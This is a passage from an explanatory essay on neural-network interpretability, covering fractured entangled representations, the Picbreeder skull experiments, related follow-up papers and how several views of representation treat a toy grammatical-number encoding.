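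Under a very broad definition, almost any neuron with a negative weight encodes the absence of something. Whether that absence matters depends on what later layers do with it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore measured how much each neuron raises or lowers the output of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A very active neuron can lower the output, so activation alone doesn't show a neuron's effect. When they chose neurons by contribution instead of activation, they could stop the network recognising a particular class by removing fewer neurons.

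An auditor could run into this problem with a neuron that promotes compliance and is suppressed by signs of danger. The texts that activate it most would be ordinary harmless requests.

### One regularity in many pieces

In all these cases, the variable has an encoding somewhere, even if it is hard to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a variable has no single encoding. The paper suggests that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms do what one could, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

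The function y = |x| gives a simple example of fracture. Two networks could compute it as

y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

and

y = k₁ × max(0, x) + k₂ × max(0, −x),

where k, k₁ and k₂ are all 1. The networks give the same output for every input, but only the first stores the slope once. Changing k alters both sides of the graph together, while changing k₁ alters only the right side.

Kumar and colleagues looked for such differences in networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15 and received random variations of them. Over many rounds, one series of these choices led to a picture of a skull. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to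 copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

Since the inputs are a grid of pixels, each neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorts the picture.

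Kumar and colleagues also changed all the weights at once in random directions. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not. They used this test, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, to address the objection that the trained network may look disorderly only because researchers are looking at individual neurons, and that a rotation might reveal a cleaner structure.

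There are better reasons to doubt that the result applies to large models. A network trained on one skull can reproduce it without learning that skulls are symmetric, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation. The comparison also favours the evolved network, because Picbreeder's users kept choosing pictures that had interesting variations and so indirectly selected for the property that the weight test measures.

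Later work suggests gradient descent doesn't always produce fracture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can reach well-organised solutions in networks with a suitable depth and pattern of connections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models in place of human users. Changing weights in the resulting skull network changed the image fairly smoothly, but no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or eyes.

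Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. This gave a picture-drawing network more regular neurons. It also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The transformer needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems as one trained only with weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small. However, faster learning is only indirect evidence of a more unified representation.

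Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether unified networks are better at keeping what they have learned. They took networks that compute |x|, trained them towards a new slope and back using only positive values of x, and then checked their outputs for negative values. Hand-built unified networks forgot much less than ordinary trained ones. But the network with separate weights k₁ and k₂ would forget nothing on this test, because training on positive values never changes k₂. The test therefore seems to detect entanglement more than fracture. Lehman and Stanley also point out that there may be several equally good ways to unify the same data. Between −1 and 1, for example, |x| could be part of a repeating triangular wave.

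### Evidence from larger models

The evidence for fracture in language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used different mechanisms for the two. But they tried each question only three times, and GPT-4 got both right. They argue that a model can answer every question correctly and still be fractured inside, like the network that copied the skull. If so, correct answers aren't evidence against fracture, and researchers have to look inside the model to test for it.

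Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of the Othello model that found many narrow rules for updating the board, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and two particular squares are occupied. The model still stores the results uniformly, as "mine" or "yours" along directions that linear probes can read. A network can therefore compute a variable with many separate rules and still encode it consistently.

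Llama's arithmetic provides evidence both for and against the hypothesis. Llama uses largely the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which is the kind of reuse that the hypothesis says is often missing. However, it is poor at explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" but better at month questions that require the same step. Its method for starting again after 12 does not seem to be available in both contexts.

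Cammarata found that nearly all the neurons in a retrained image model are easy to interpret, which is also evidence against the encoding being a disorderly patchwork. It is weaker evidence against fracture, because two neurons can each have a clear meaning and still both encode the same regularity.

### What the five views would say

Suppose a language model always chooses the right verb form, but its activation stores grammatical number differently for living things and objects. The activation has three values, each 1 or −1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The first value shows whether the subject is a living thing. If it is, the second is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the third is unrelated to grammatical number. For objects, the second and third values swap roles.

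In the shared-information view, the encoding is complete because the activation determines whether the subject is plural, even though the rule has two parts.

A supporter of the readability view would say the answer depends on the reader. A linear probe trained on animals would be right every time on animals and half the time on tools. A linear probe trained on both can classify at most seven of the eight combinations correctly, for the same reason that no line can read the signs encoding. A probe with a few extra neurons would make no errors.

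In the linear view, the model has no direction for "plural". A defender of this view would probably say that the model's real features are "plural living thing" and "plural object". This describes the activations well but leaves out what the two features have in common. Similarly, the view based on curved shapes can describe how values are arranged within each context, but it doesn't show that two separate arrangements belong to the same variable.

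The causal view's answer depends on the alignment map. If we copy only the activation's second coordinate between random pairs of sentences, the verb matches the source's grammatical number 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But we can reversibly re-describe the activation by exchanging the second and third coordinates whenever the sentence's subject names an object. Grammatical number then has its own coordinate, and copying it makes the verb match the source every time. This perfect score accurately reflects what the later layers do with the activation, but it obscures the two separate ways the model handles grammatical number.

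*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a case where two representations match on ordinary data but differ under intervention. In this example, the intervention has to change the weights, because swapping activations can succeed every time. We could train the model to use a new plural verb form with animals, then test whether it also uses the form with tools. The five views mostly concern activations in a network with fixed weights, so they don't predict the result. An auditor would need to know the result before relying on a repair. If a model represents danger separately for chemistry and for hacking, teaching it to refuse dangerous chemistry requests may not change how it responds to dangerous hacking requests.
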